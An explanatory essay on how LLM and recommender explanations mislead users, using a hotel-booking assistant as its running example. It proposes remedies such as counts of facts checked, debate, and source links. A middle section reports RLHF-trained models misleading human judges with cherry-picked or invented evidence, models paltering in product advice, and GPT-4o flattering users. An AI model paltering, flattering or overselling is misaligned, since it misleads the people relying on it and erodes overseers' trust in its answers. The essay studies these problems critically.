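*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) defines an explanation as misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. This definition, too, makes no reference to intent. It covers inaccurate framing as well as false statements, so a list of true facts can count as inaccurate if it gives the user a wrong picture. An explanation may leave out nonessential details, but it is hard to describe dirty bathrooms as nonessential.

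### Paltering

Suppose the traveller asks, "Will I sleep well there?" The assistant could lie and say that the street is quiet. Or it could answer truthfully that the rooms are new, which suggests a comfortable night. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this second approach **paltering**, "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". They distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passive. The assistant would lie by omission if the traveller said she was looking forward to a quiet weekend and it did not correct her.

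Rogers and colleagues treat paltering as a form of deception, and they defined it for participants as "knowingly" leading others to a false conclusion. By that definition, the commission assistant's designers are paltering if they know what customers will conclude from the list. The designers of the other two assistants are not paltering, although their customers form the same false impression.

In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer's firm had always built housing but now planned a commercial development, and the researchers prompted each seller to ask about this. Some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered, which means misleading someone with true statements, and began their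 answer with "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter misled sellers about as well as the lie did. Until sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally, so their trust did not help them tell which buyers were misleading them. After they learned it, their trust in buyers who had paltered fell by almost two points on a seven-point scale.

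These buyers dodged a direct question, but the assistant gives its list without being asked. In a later experiment by Rogers and colleagues, people judged paltering less ethical when it answered a direct question. A traveller who reads the assistant's list and later hears the building site may therefore be more forgiving than the sellers were.

People also seem more comfortable paltering than lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start, to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could tell the truth or lie, and 55% lied. Others could tell the truth or palter by saying that the car had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before, and 71% paltered, even though this gave a 60% chance of a sale and lying gave 80%. A company that would never advertise a noisy street as quiet may also see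 nothing wrong with mentioning only the new rooms.

In a survey of 184 executives for the same paper, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied. There is more reason for caution about this survey than about the experiments. Harvard University has since found that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors say she was involved in collecting data for this survey but not for the paper's other studies, and the fourth does not know, according to *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors page on who collected the paper's data.

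### Dark patterns and pitfalls

Designers use the term **dark pattern** for an interface that steers people to act against their interests, such as one that makes a subscription easy to start but very hard to cancel. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to explanations in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*. The commission assistant's list fits the term.

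Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, argue that explanations can also do unintended harm. In their main example, both people who had studied AI and people who had not put unwarranted faith in an explanation made up of numbers. The approval assistant and the listing assistant have pitfalls of this kind.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The company can quickly delete the commission assistant's instruction, but it has to change the approval assistant's training and give the listing assistant other sources, such as guest reviews. A pitfall can also become much closer to a dark pattern if the company's own tests show that customers misread the list and it keeps the list because bookings are up.

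### Selling the hotel and describing it

*Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* lists seven aims for explanations. The two most likely to conflict here are persuasiveness (convincing users to try or buy something) and effectiveness (helping users make choices they remain happy with). The other five are transparency (showing how the system works), scrutability (letting users tell the system it is wrong), trust (raising users' confidence in the system), efficiency (saving users time) and satisfaction (making the system pleasant to use).

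When the hotel suits the traveller, an explanation that gets her to book is both persuasive and effective. When it doesn't, the same explanation is still persuasive but no longer effective, because an effective one should put her off.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005) proposed a way to measure the difference:

1. The user reads the explanation and rates how much she expects to like the item.
2. She tries the item.
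3. She rates it again.

The explanation is effective if the rating the traveller expects to give the hotel is close to the one she gives after her stay. If she expects to give it 8 out of 10 and then gives it 4, the explanation oversold the hotel by four points. Researchers need to look at the individual differences as well as their average, since overselling one hotel by four points and underselling another by four would give an average difference of zero, which is a perfect score.

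Bilgic and Mooney asked people to rate recommended books twice, first from an explanation alone and then after looking at further information about the book, without reading all of it. People overrated books when the explanation was a chart of similar readers' ratings, a style that earlier research had found very persuasive. Explanations that listed keywords from a book's description gave them a more accurate idea of it.

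Users' satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of its effectiveness. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* reports four experiments on films and cameras that compared explanations tailored to each user's interests with untailored ones. Tailoring made the explanations less effective, although it may have made users more satisfied with them.

In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) directly varied the balance of good and bad points. They asked 129 people which of three films they would most like to watch. The researchers had used each person's ratings of other films to predict which of the three that person would like most and least. In the neutral version, every film came with two good and two bad points from reviews. In the biased versions, one randomly chosen film got three or four good points and at most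 one bad point, or the reverse.

| Predicted preference | Chosen with neutral explanations | Chosen when its own explanation was favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Most liked | 40% | 49% |
| Middle | 28% | 42% |
| Least liked | 32% | 38% |

Balog and colleagues emphasise that favourable explanations raised choices of the least suitable film by almost 19% in relative terms, from 32% to 38%, but the margins of error for the two figures overlap. The pooled result is stronger evidence, because a film picked at random from three should be chosen a third of the time, but films with favourable explanations were chosen about 43% of the time. With roughly 500 such choices, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

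It is less certain that anyone chose badly as a result. Nobody watched the films, and the predictions were rough, since people shown no explanations chose the predicted favourite only 43% of the time. The favourable list also appeared beside two balanced ones, which probably made its film look better by comparison. If a booking site gave every hotel a flattering list, no hotel would have that advantage, but travellers might still overrate them all.

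### How training on approval rewards a convincing answer

Nobody told the approval assistant to leave out the bad points. Companies commonly train language models with **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, which works roughly like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person chooses the one she prefers.
3. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer.
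4. The training program adjusts the first model so that it produces answers with higher predicted approval.

This training rewards correct answers if the person can tell which answer is correct. Otherwise, she chooses based on how good each answer looks, and the training rewards whatever makes an answer look good.

Made-up approval figures for the hotel illustrate how strong this pressure can be. Suppose people rate each answer before they travel. When the assistant shows only favourable facts instead of all ten facts, approval rises from 70% to 90% for right recommendations and from 20% to 80% for wrong ones.

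| What the assistant shows | Approval if 60% of its recommendations are right | Approval if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | 50% | 60% |
| Favourable facts only | 86% | 88% |

Leaving out a hotel's drawbacks raises approval by 36 points, while recommending much better hotels raises it by only 10. Once the drawbacks are left out, recommending better hotels adds only 2 points, so the training barely rewards good recommendations any more. If people gave their ratings after the stay instead, noise and dirty bathrooms would lower the ratings even if the explanation hadn't mentioned them.

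Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated the effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to win approval, without asking them to mislead anyone, and then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training made answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18.3 points on programming problems. Some of the trained models' arguments used cherry-picked or invented evidence.

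The time limit matters because people with an hour to check would have caught more mistakes. But most people who ask a chatbot for advice do not spend that long checking the answer.

Liang, Hu and colleagues later reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) that training on human feedback made a model palter more often when advising customers on products in a simulated marketplace. A language model judged which answers counted as paltering, so the exact rates depend on its judgment.

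A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had probably weakened the part of the training that kept such behaviour in check. The company withdrew the update within days, but flattery is easy to recognise. It would be much harder to tell from an assistant's answers alone that it had learned to leave out drawbacks, such as a noisy street.

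### Facts as a means of persuasion

A company or training process that favours persuasive explanations will probably favour ones with many facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested this in experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

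Models were more persuasive when they packed their messages with facts. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, and extra training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, possibly because a model asked for more and more supporting facts runs out of true ones.

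These results extend the finding that people with little at stake agree more with longer lists of arguments. But political questions often have no correct answer, so the experiments can't show whether people's opinions got worse. An assistant that takes its facts from a reliable hotel database also has less opportunity to invent them.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, used statements that were definitely true or false. Their 589 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI that was sometimes wrong, and could then change their ratings. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false. Others also saw a reason, which the language model GPT-3 had generated by completing the sentence "This is true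 because" or "This is false because".

For news headlines, the effects of wrong feedback were as follows.

| Headline | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Additional effect of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, called true | belief rose by 0.71 points | rose by a further 0.32 |
| True headline, called false | belief fell by 1.72 points | fell by a further 0.72 |

As with the medical students who received wrong diagnoses, the verdict alone accounted for most of the harm, and adding a reason increased it. Reasons that did not logically support the verdict persuaded people less. People who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were not significantly harder to mislead.

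Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this may be because deceptive explanations are more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that ratings had more room to move in the deceptive direction. If someone already rates a true headline 4 out of 5, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, but a deceptive one can lower it by three. Because the deceptive explanations were inaccurate, this experiment does not test whether true supporting facts mislead people.

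Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, came closer to doing so. They asked 162 people to make predictions that are hard to judge, such as whether a person was at high risk of a stroke or whether it would rain the next day. Participants then saw the prediction of a system called SAL3, which guessed at random and so was right half the time.

Half of the design resembles the commission assistant. For each guess, a program searched real records for similar cases. If at least 60% of them agreed with the guess, the program could report that percentage. In one example, 86.36% of people with similar values were at low risk of a stroke. If fewer than 60% agreed, the program left out the percentage and listed features that, if different, would supposedly have changed the guess.

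When SAL3 disagreed with a participant's first answer, the odds that the participant switched to its answer were about twice as high with an explanation as without one (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers and reported more trust in the system.

The explanations used accurate records but gave a false account of how SAL3 made its prediction. They presented the prediction as made "because" of the similar cases, which SAL3 had not used. Sadeghi and colleagues' statement that the information was neither wrong nor fabricated is therefore true of the records but not of this causal claim. Because the experiment combined true facts with a false account of the system, it can't separate their effects.

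### Persuading people of the truth

Persuasion can benefit the user when the conclusion is true. A doctor who talks a frightened patient into an operation he needs helps him, even if she dwells on the benefits. Danry and colleagues found that correct feedback, with or without reasons, moved people's beliefs towards the truth. A booking company could similarly argue that listing a hotel's good points helps nervous travellers to accept good hotels.

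This defence holds only to the extent that persuasion works better for true conclusions than for false ones, and the film experiment gives little evidence that it does. Favourable explanations raised choices of the most suitable film by 9 points and of the least suitable by 6, a difference well within the margin of error. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are even less encouraging, because the more persuasive methods produced less accurate claims.

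In the earlier comparison with the guesthouse, the company could truthfully say that the traveller ended up in 84 more good hotels when she saw only its four good points than she would have if she had seen all ten facts. But she also ended up in 181 more bad ones, which left her €8,825 worse off over the 1,000 recommendations.

The company could avoid this loss by using the favourable list only for hotels it knew to be right. But if it could identify those hotels, it could simply stop recommending the others. Travellers might still reject good hotels out of caution, and then some persuasion would help them. The company could try to persuade them by publishing how often its customers were happy with their stay. A good record would give travellers a reason to accept its recommendations, and a company with worse hotels could not honestly claim the same record.

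## What a well-designed explanation needs

The case against the four hotel facts depends on all of its premises, so a designer can defeat it by making any one of them false. Six requirements follow. The evidence is much better for some than for others, and each has a drawback for the company or the traveller.

### Say which reasons the system used

The assistant chose the added facts because they support the hotel, but the traveller can't see this on the screen. The assistant could label them, writing "we ranked hotels by distance from the station" next to the reasons it used to choose the hotel and "we looked these up afterwards" next to the added facts.

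The label mainly helps her understand how the assistant chooses. If she sees that it used distance to pick this hotel, she can expect the next one it recommends to be near a station too. The label should also stop her from counting the used reasons twice, though she may give them extra weight because "the reason we chose it" sounds more important than "we also noticed". The case for labels is mostly theoretical, and a company should test how customers read them before relying on them.

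The main difficulty is finding out which facts affected the recommendation. A program that ranks hotels by a formula can log its inputs, much as XPLAIN recorded its steps in the 1980s. A company using a language model would have to alter each fact and check whether the recommendation changes, which means many extra runs for every hotel. A wrong label would be worse than no label, because the traveller would have a reason to believe it.

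Labels also do nothing about the six facts that the assistant left out.

### Choose facts that a bad hotel would lack

The assistant can find support for a bad hotel because many supporting facts are true of bad hotels too. Suppose 80% of the right hotels it recommends offer free cancellation, and so do 76% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is only 1.05, so free cancellation should raise the traveller's confidence from 60% to 61%. Suppose instead that last month's guests gave high marks for sleep to 60% of the right hotels and 15% of the wrong ones. That likelihood ratio is 4, so high marks for sleep should raise her confidence from 60% to 86%.

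Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, build explanations from the **weight of evidence**, which is the logarithm of this quantity. Facts in favour get positive weights and facts against get negative ones, and users can add them up if the facts are independent. With the probabilities from the hotel calculation and natural logarithms, each favourable fact weighs +0.56 and each unfavourable one −0.69. Four favourable facts and six unfavourable ones total −1.92, so the full list counts against the hotel.

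Somebody has to estimate these weights from records of past stays, and bad estimates mislead users. In an experiment on house prices, Le and colleagues showed people one house for which all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Everyone chose the medium price, although the house's actual price was high.

Strong facts can also be cherry-picked. An assistant with fifty demanding tests could report only the two that the hotel happened to pass. To prevent this, it should choose its topics before it looks at the hotel and report whatever it finds. Under this rule, four good facts do justify 93% confidence. The traveller could also choose the topics herself. But if the assistant then searches for hotels that do well on those topics, all its recommendations will do well on them, and the facts will no longer help her tell right recommendations from wrong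 ones.

### Give the case against, and say how much you checked

If the traveller doesn't discount enough for how the facts were chosen, the explanation can correct for this. In the simplified hotel example, the sentence "Four of the ten things we checked are in its favour" should be enough to take her from 71% to 18% without naming any drawbacks. Real facts differ in importance, and she will probably care more about dirty bathrooms than slow wifi, so she also needs to see the strongest facts against the hotel.

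An assistant can select which drawbacks to show as carefully as it selects merits. Suppose it shows four good facts and one bad one whenever it can. With the earlier probabilities, it can do this for 96% of right recommendations and 62% of wrong ones, so a traveller who knows the rule should be 70% sure of the hotel. She should have been 71% sure without the drawback, so she learns almost nothing from it. If she doesn't account for this selection, she will be 88% sure. She may also trust the assistant more because it seems candid. The number of facts checked is much harder to manipulate, although a company could still inflate it by checking trivial things, such as whether the lobby has umbrellas.

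The opposite danger is **false balance**, which makes a one-sided case look even. Suppose an excellent hotel has nine good points and one bad one. A traveller who knows all ten should be 99% sure of it. If the assistant shows her only one point on each side and she takes them at face value, she will be 57% sure.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured both the benefit and the harm of arguing both sides of a claim, using that year's ChatGPT. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each. Other people had used Wikipedia to write claims that were deliberately hard to check, and half were false. One group read a one-sided explanation of ChatGPT's verdict. Another read a **contrastive explanation**, which here means an argument that the claim was true beside an argument that it was false. The table shows how accurate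 people were when ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |

Contrastive explanations kept people from accepting many of ChatGPT's mistakes but made them doubt many of its correct verdicts. Because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the time, people judged more accurately on average with one-sided explanations. On these figures, contrastive explanations would be better only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time. The break-even point was similar, at 64%, in the examination experiment by Palod and colleagues, where two-sided explanations helped people judge more accurately than the answer alone did.

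Participants mostly decided by judging which side argued better. ChatGPT sometimes helped them by failing to argue for the wrong side when Si and colleagues told it to, so that both arguments pointed to the same answer. Newer models probably reveal the answer this way less often. Participants did about as well with the passages as with the contrastive explanations, but they needed two and a half minutes per claim to read the passages, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

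A designer can reduce false balance by making the explanation as one-sided as the evidence. For example, "Nine of the ten things we checked about this hotel are in its favour, and the exception is the slow wifi" gives the drawback without suggesting that the hotel is a doubtful choice.

### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical remedy, that AI tools stop making recommendations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the usual approach as "recommend and defend". Under Miller's alternative, **evaluative AI**, a tool for skin diagnosis would rule out unlikely conditions, list several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and give evidence for and against each. The doctor would then decide. Because the tool wouldn't make a recommendation, it couldn't select facts to support one.

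Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model advising them was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence bearing on it. Another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction.

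| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Its evidence only | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for every price | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People judged probabilities best overall when they saw evidence for every price, and the session took no longer, at about 18 minutes. But overreliance seems to have fallen because the prediction was hidden, since the groups that did not see it were almost equally likely to agree with a wrong one. The evidence about the other prices let people recognise the right answer without being told, which reduced disagreement with right predictions from 41.3% to 24.4%.

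How much the remaining underreliance matters depends on the model's accuracy. If people behaved the same way with a better model, showing its prediction would produce fewer of these errors than withholding it once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. Withholding the prediction therefore has a greater downside when the model is more accurate.

A later test was less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gave people 20 facts about each of four individuals, asked them to estimate the probability that each earned more than the median income, and paid up to £6 for accurate estimates. One group had no help. The other four had a recommendation, evidence for and against, both, or evidence they could open by pressing a button. The button version was closest to Miller's proposal because users chose what to look at, but it did not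 significantly improve decisions, and people engaged only superficially with the evidence. Le and colleagues' participants had only six facts and saw some evidence without asking for it, which may be why they used it more.

The proposal also suits doctors better than travellers, because a doctor may have three plausible diagnoses to consider, while a traveller to Lisbon has dozens of plausible hotels. Somebody has to narrow those hotels to a shortlist, and if the assistant does it, the assistant is still making the selection, only at an earlier step.

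### Two advocates instead of one

Another way to bring out contrary facts is to give someone a motive to find them. In **debate**, two advisers argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and each can point out what the other omitted. Si and colleagues compare their contrastive explanations to a single-turn debate, in which neither side can reply.

Giving an opposing adviser the chance to reply to an explanation may help users a good deal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the advisers could read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. More skilled advisers made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when there was only one adviser. This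 fits the worry that supporting facts can mislead users, because a skilled adviser can make a wrong answer more convincing when nobody replies.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used language models as judges. Debate again did better than a single adviser assigned a side at random. Debate also did better than giving the judge no advice when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed otherwise. The traveller's situation is like the one where debate helped, since the assistant has ten facts about the hotel and she has none.

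*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining debate with evidence for each option. Several models, drawing on different sources and styles of reasoning, would deliberate about the options. This is a research agenda and not yet a tested design. For the traveller, a modest version would be a second assistant that has access to the same ten facts and is instructed to argue for the guesthouse.

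### Let the user check each fact

Supporting facts make the traveller more confident as soon as she reads them, but if she can check them, her confidence can depend on what she finds. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that sources also seem to help people resist wrong answers.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested three kinds of help. They showed 21 online workers pairs of AI answers to the same question, one good and one poor, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the pair again with one of these additions:

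- **Supporting passages:** a list of the texts behind the answer.
- **Links from statements to sources:** the same texts, attached to the individual statements they support.
- **Coverage:** a note on whether the answer dealt with several aspects of the topic, or left relevant ones out.

Across 300 comparisons, workers trusted the good answer more than the poor one 84 times without the additions and 165 times with them. Links from statements to sources moved workers from the poor answer to the good one 27 times, passages did so 23 times, and notes on coverage did so 19 times.

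These results probably overstate how well the method works. The poor answers had no sources, so workers instead saw a notice that the answer had "no traceable origin" or might miss important points. Few booking sites would show such a notice with their own advice. The experiment also measured stated trust, and six of the workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Many people had at first preferred the poor answer because it was clearer or gave practical examples. Some ignored sources on questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best, and travellers may do the same when choosing hotels.

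Lower trust doesn't necessarily change what people do either. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for asking a language model about scientific papers. The interface splits each answer into claims, matches them to claims and evidence in the papers, and lists in red the relevant claims that the answer left out. This comes close to showing the traveller the six missing facts. In the study, 26 NASA researchers edited drafts written by a language model, using PaperTrail for one task and ordinary source links for the other.

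| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. More than half mentioned a lack of time, since they had about 20 minutes for each task, and one wrote of having "depended on the AI more" because of it. The similarity measure can't show whether they removed the right sentences, but the result is a reason to be careful about judging an explanation by how sceptical people say they feel.

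### Ask for the user's judgment first

A traveller who forms her own view before seeing the assistant's list can compare the two, so she may discount the list more. Deciding first takes time, so designers usually suggest it only for important decisions. Some earlier experiments supported the idea. For example, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people who decided first overrelied less than people who saw the advice and an explanation at once.

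In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found the reverse. They recruited 300 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI got 11 of the 15 right. Half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the others made their own first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Within each half, some also saw a one-sided explanation, made up of the three facts that best fitted the AI's prediction.

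Deciding first increased overreliance, with or without the explanation. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high, and the average session took 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's view of it. The participants earned a flat fee and no student's future was at stake, so people might behave differently when mistakes have consequences. Even so, a designer can't assume that deciding first will help.

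It would also be an odd request in the hotel example, because the traveller knows nothing about the hotel until the assistant tells her. The assistant would do better to ask what matters to her before it searches, and then report on those things whether the news is good or bad.

### Fitting the explanation to the user's trust

The same explanation may help a suspicious user and harm a trusting one. *Adjust for Trust* tested this by having people rate their trust in an AI after each of 30 problems. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly, compared with 8% when they trusted it less. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses.

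The researchers then had the AI give supporting reasons when a person's trust fell below 5 out of 10, and reasons it might be wrong when trust rose above 8. In a version with a real language model and 60 people answering science questions, underreliance at low trust was 44.4% with these explanations and 65.1% without them. Overreliance at high trust was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without. Giving these kinds of explanation regardless of trust worked less well, and constant supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

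A booking site would struggle to copy this method because the participants learned the right answer after every problem, so they could adjust their trust accordingly, and they reported that trust each time. When the researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour, they did badly at detecting when it was high or low. A company could also abuse the method by showing a hotel's merits only to customers who doubt it, even when the hotel is bad and their doubt is justified. *Adjust for Trust* also tried making trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding, which reduced overreliance without anyone having to choose which facts to show.

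### Test the explanation on wrong recommendations

To find out whether its explanations make customers accept more wrong hotel recommendations, a company has to test them on wrong recommendations as well as right ones. It should compare at least three versions (the recommendation alone, the current explanation and the new one) and record separately how often people accept right and wrong recommendations. The wrong recommendations should be ones the assistant actually made, because errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to spot.

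The company can test this without real stays by using hotels that earlier guests have already judged, hiding the verdicts and asking volunteers which hotels they would book. It would need roughly 2,700 independent judgments of wrong hotels for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as the 3.8 points in the examination experiment. A large booking site could collect these in an afternoon, but a hospital testing a diagnostic tool could not.

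### The hotel explanation, rewritten

Suppose the assistant asks the traveller what matters most before it searches, and she says sleep, cleanliness and price. It ranks hotels by their distance from the station and whether the price includes breakfast, and it looks up everything else afterwards. It could then write:

> We suggest the hotel by the station, at €120 a night, although only four of the ten things we checked are in its favour. You asked about sleep, cleanliness and price. The street is noisy at night and there is a building site next door. Eleven of the last 40 guests complained about dirty bathrooms (all reviews). The room is €20 over your budget, though you would save about €12 on breakfast and €10 on a taxi. We picked it because it is 300 metres from the station (map) and the price includes breakfast. We looked up the rest afterwards. The rooms are new and cancellation is free,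 but there is no lift and the wifi is slow. You could also consider the guesthouse across town, at €90 a night. It is quiet and clean, but far from the station, and it does not serve breakfast. Six of the same ten things are in its favour.

Each change does a different job.

- **The question about her priorities** stops the assistant from choosing its main topics to suit the hotel.
- **The count of four out of ten** does the discounting for her. It would also prevent false balance if the hotel were a good one.
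- **The number of complaints** is a fact that should differ between good and bad hotels, unlike free cancellation.
- **The reasons for picking the hotel** tell her what to expect next time. She can see that the assistant ranks hotels by convenience and not by cleanliness, so she should check the reviews in Porto too.
- **The link to all the reviews** lets her look for problems that the assistant missed.
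- **The guesthouse** gives her a comparison, which no list of facts about one hotel can provide.

The new version takes about 40 seconds longer to read. In the earlier comparison, seeing all ten facts was worth about €8.80 more per recommendation than seeing only the four good ones, so most travellers should find the extra time worthwhile. Someone booking a cheap room for one night may not, so the assistant could show her just the opening paragraph and let her expand the rest.

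The company still has to test whether people choose better with this version, but it may first find a problem with the recommendation itself. A hotel with four good points out of ten has an 18% chance of being the right choice, and the guesthouse has a 73% chance if the same figures apply to it. An assistant that had to write this explanation would have good reason to recommend the guesthouse.
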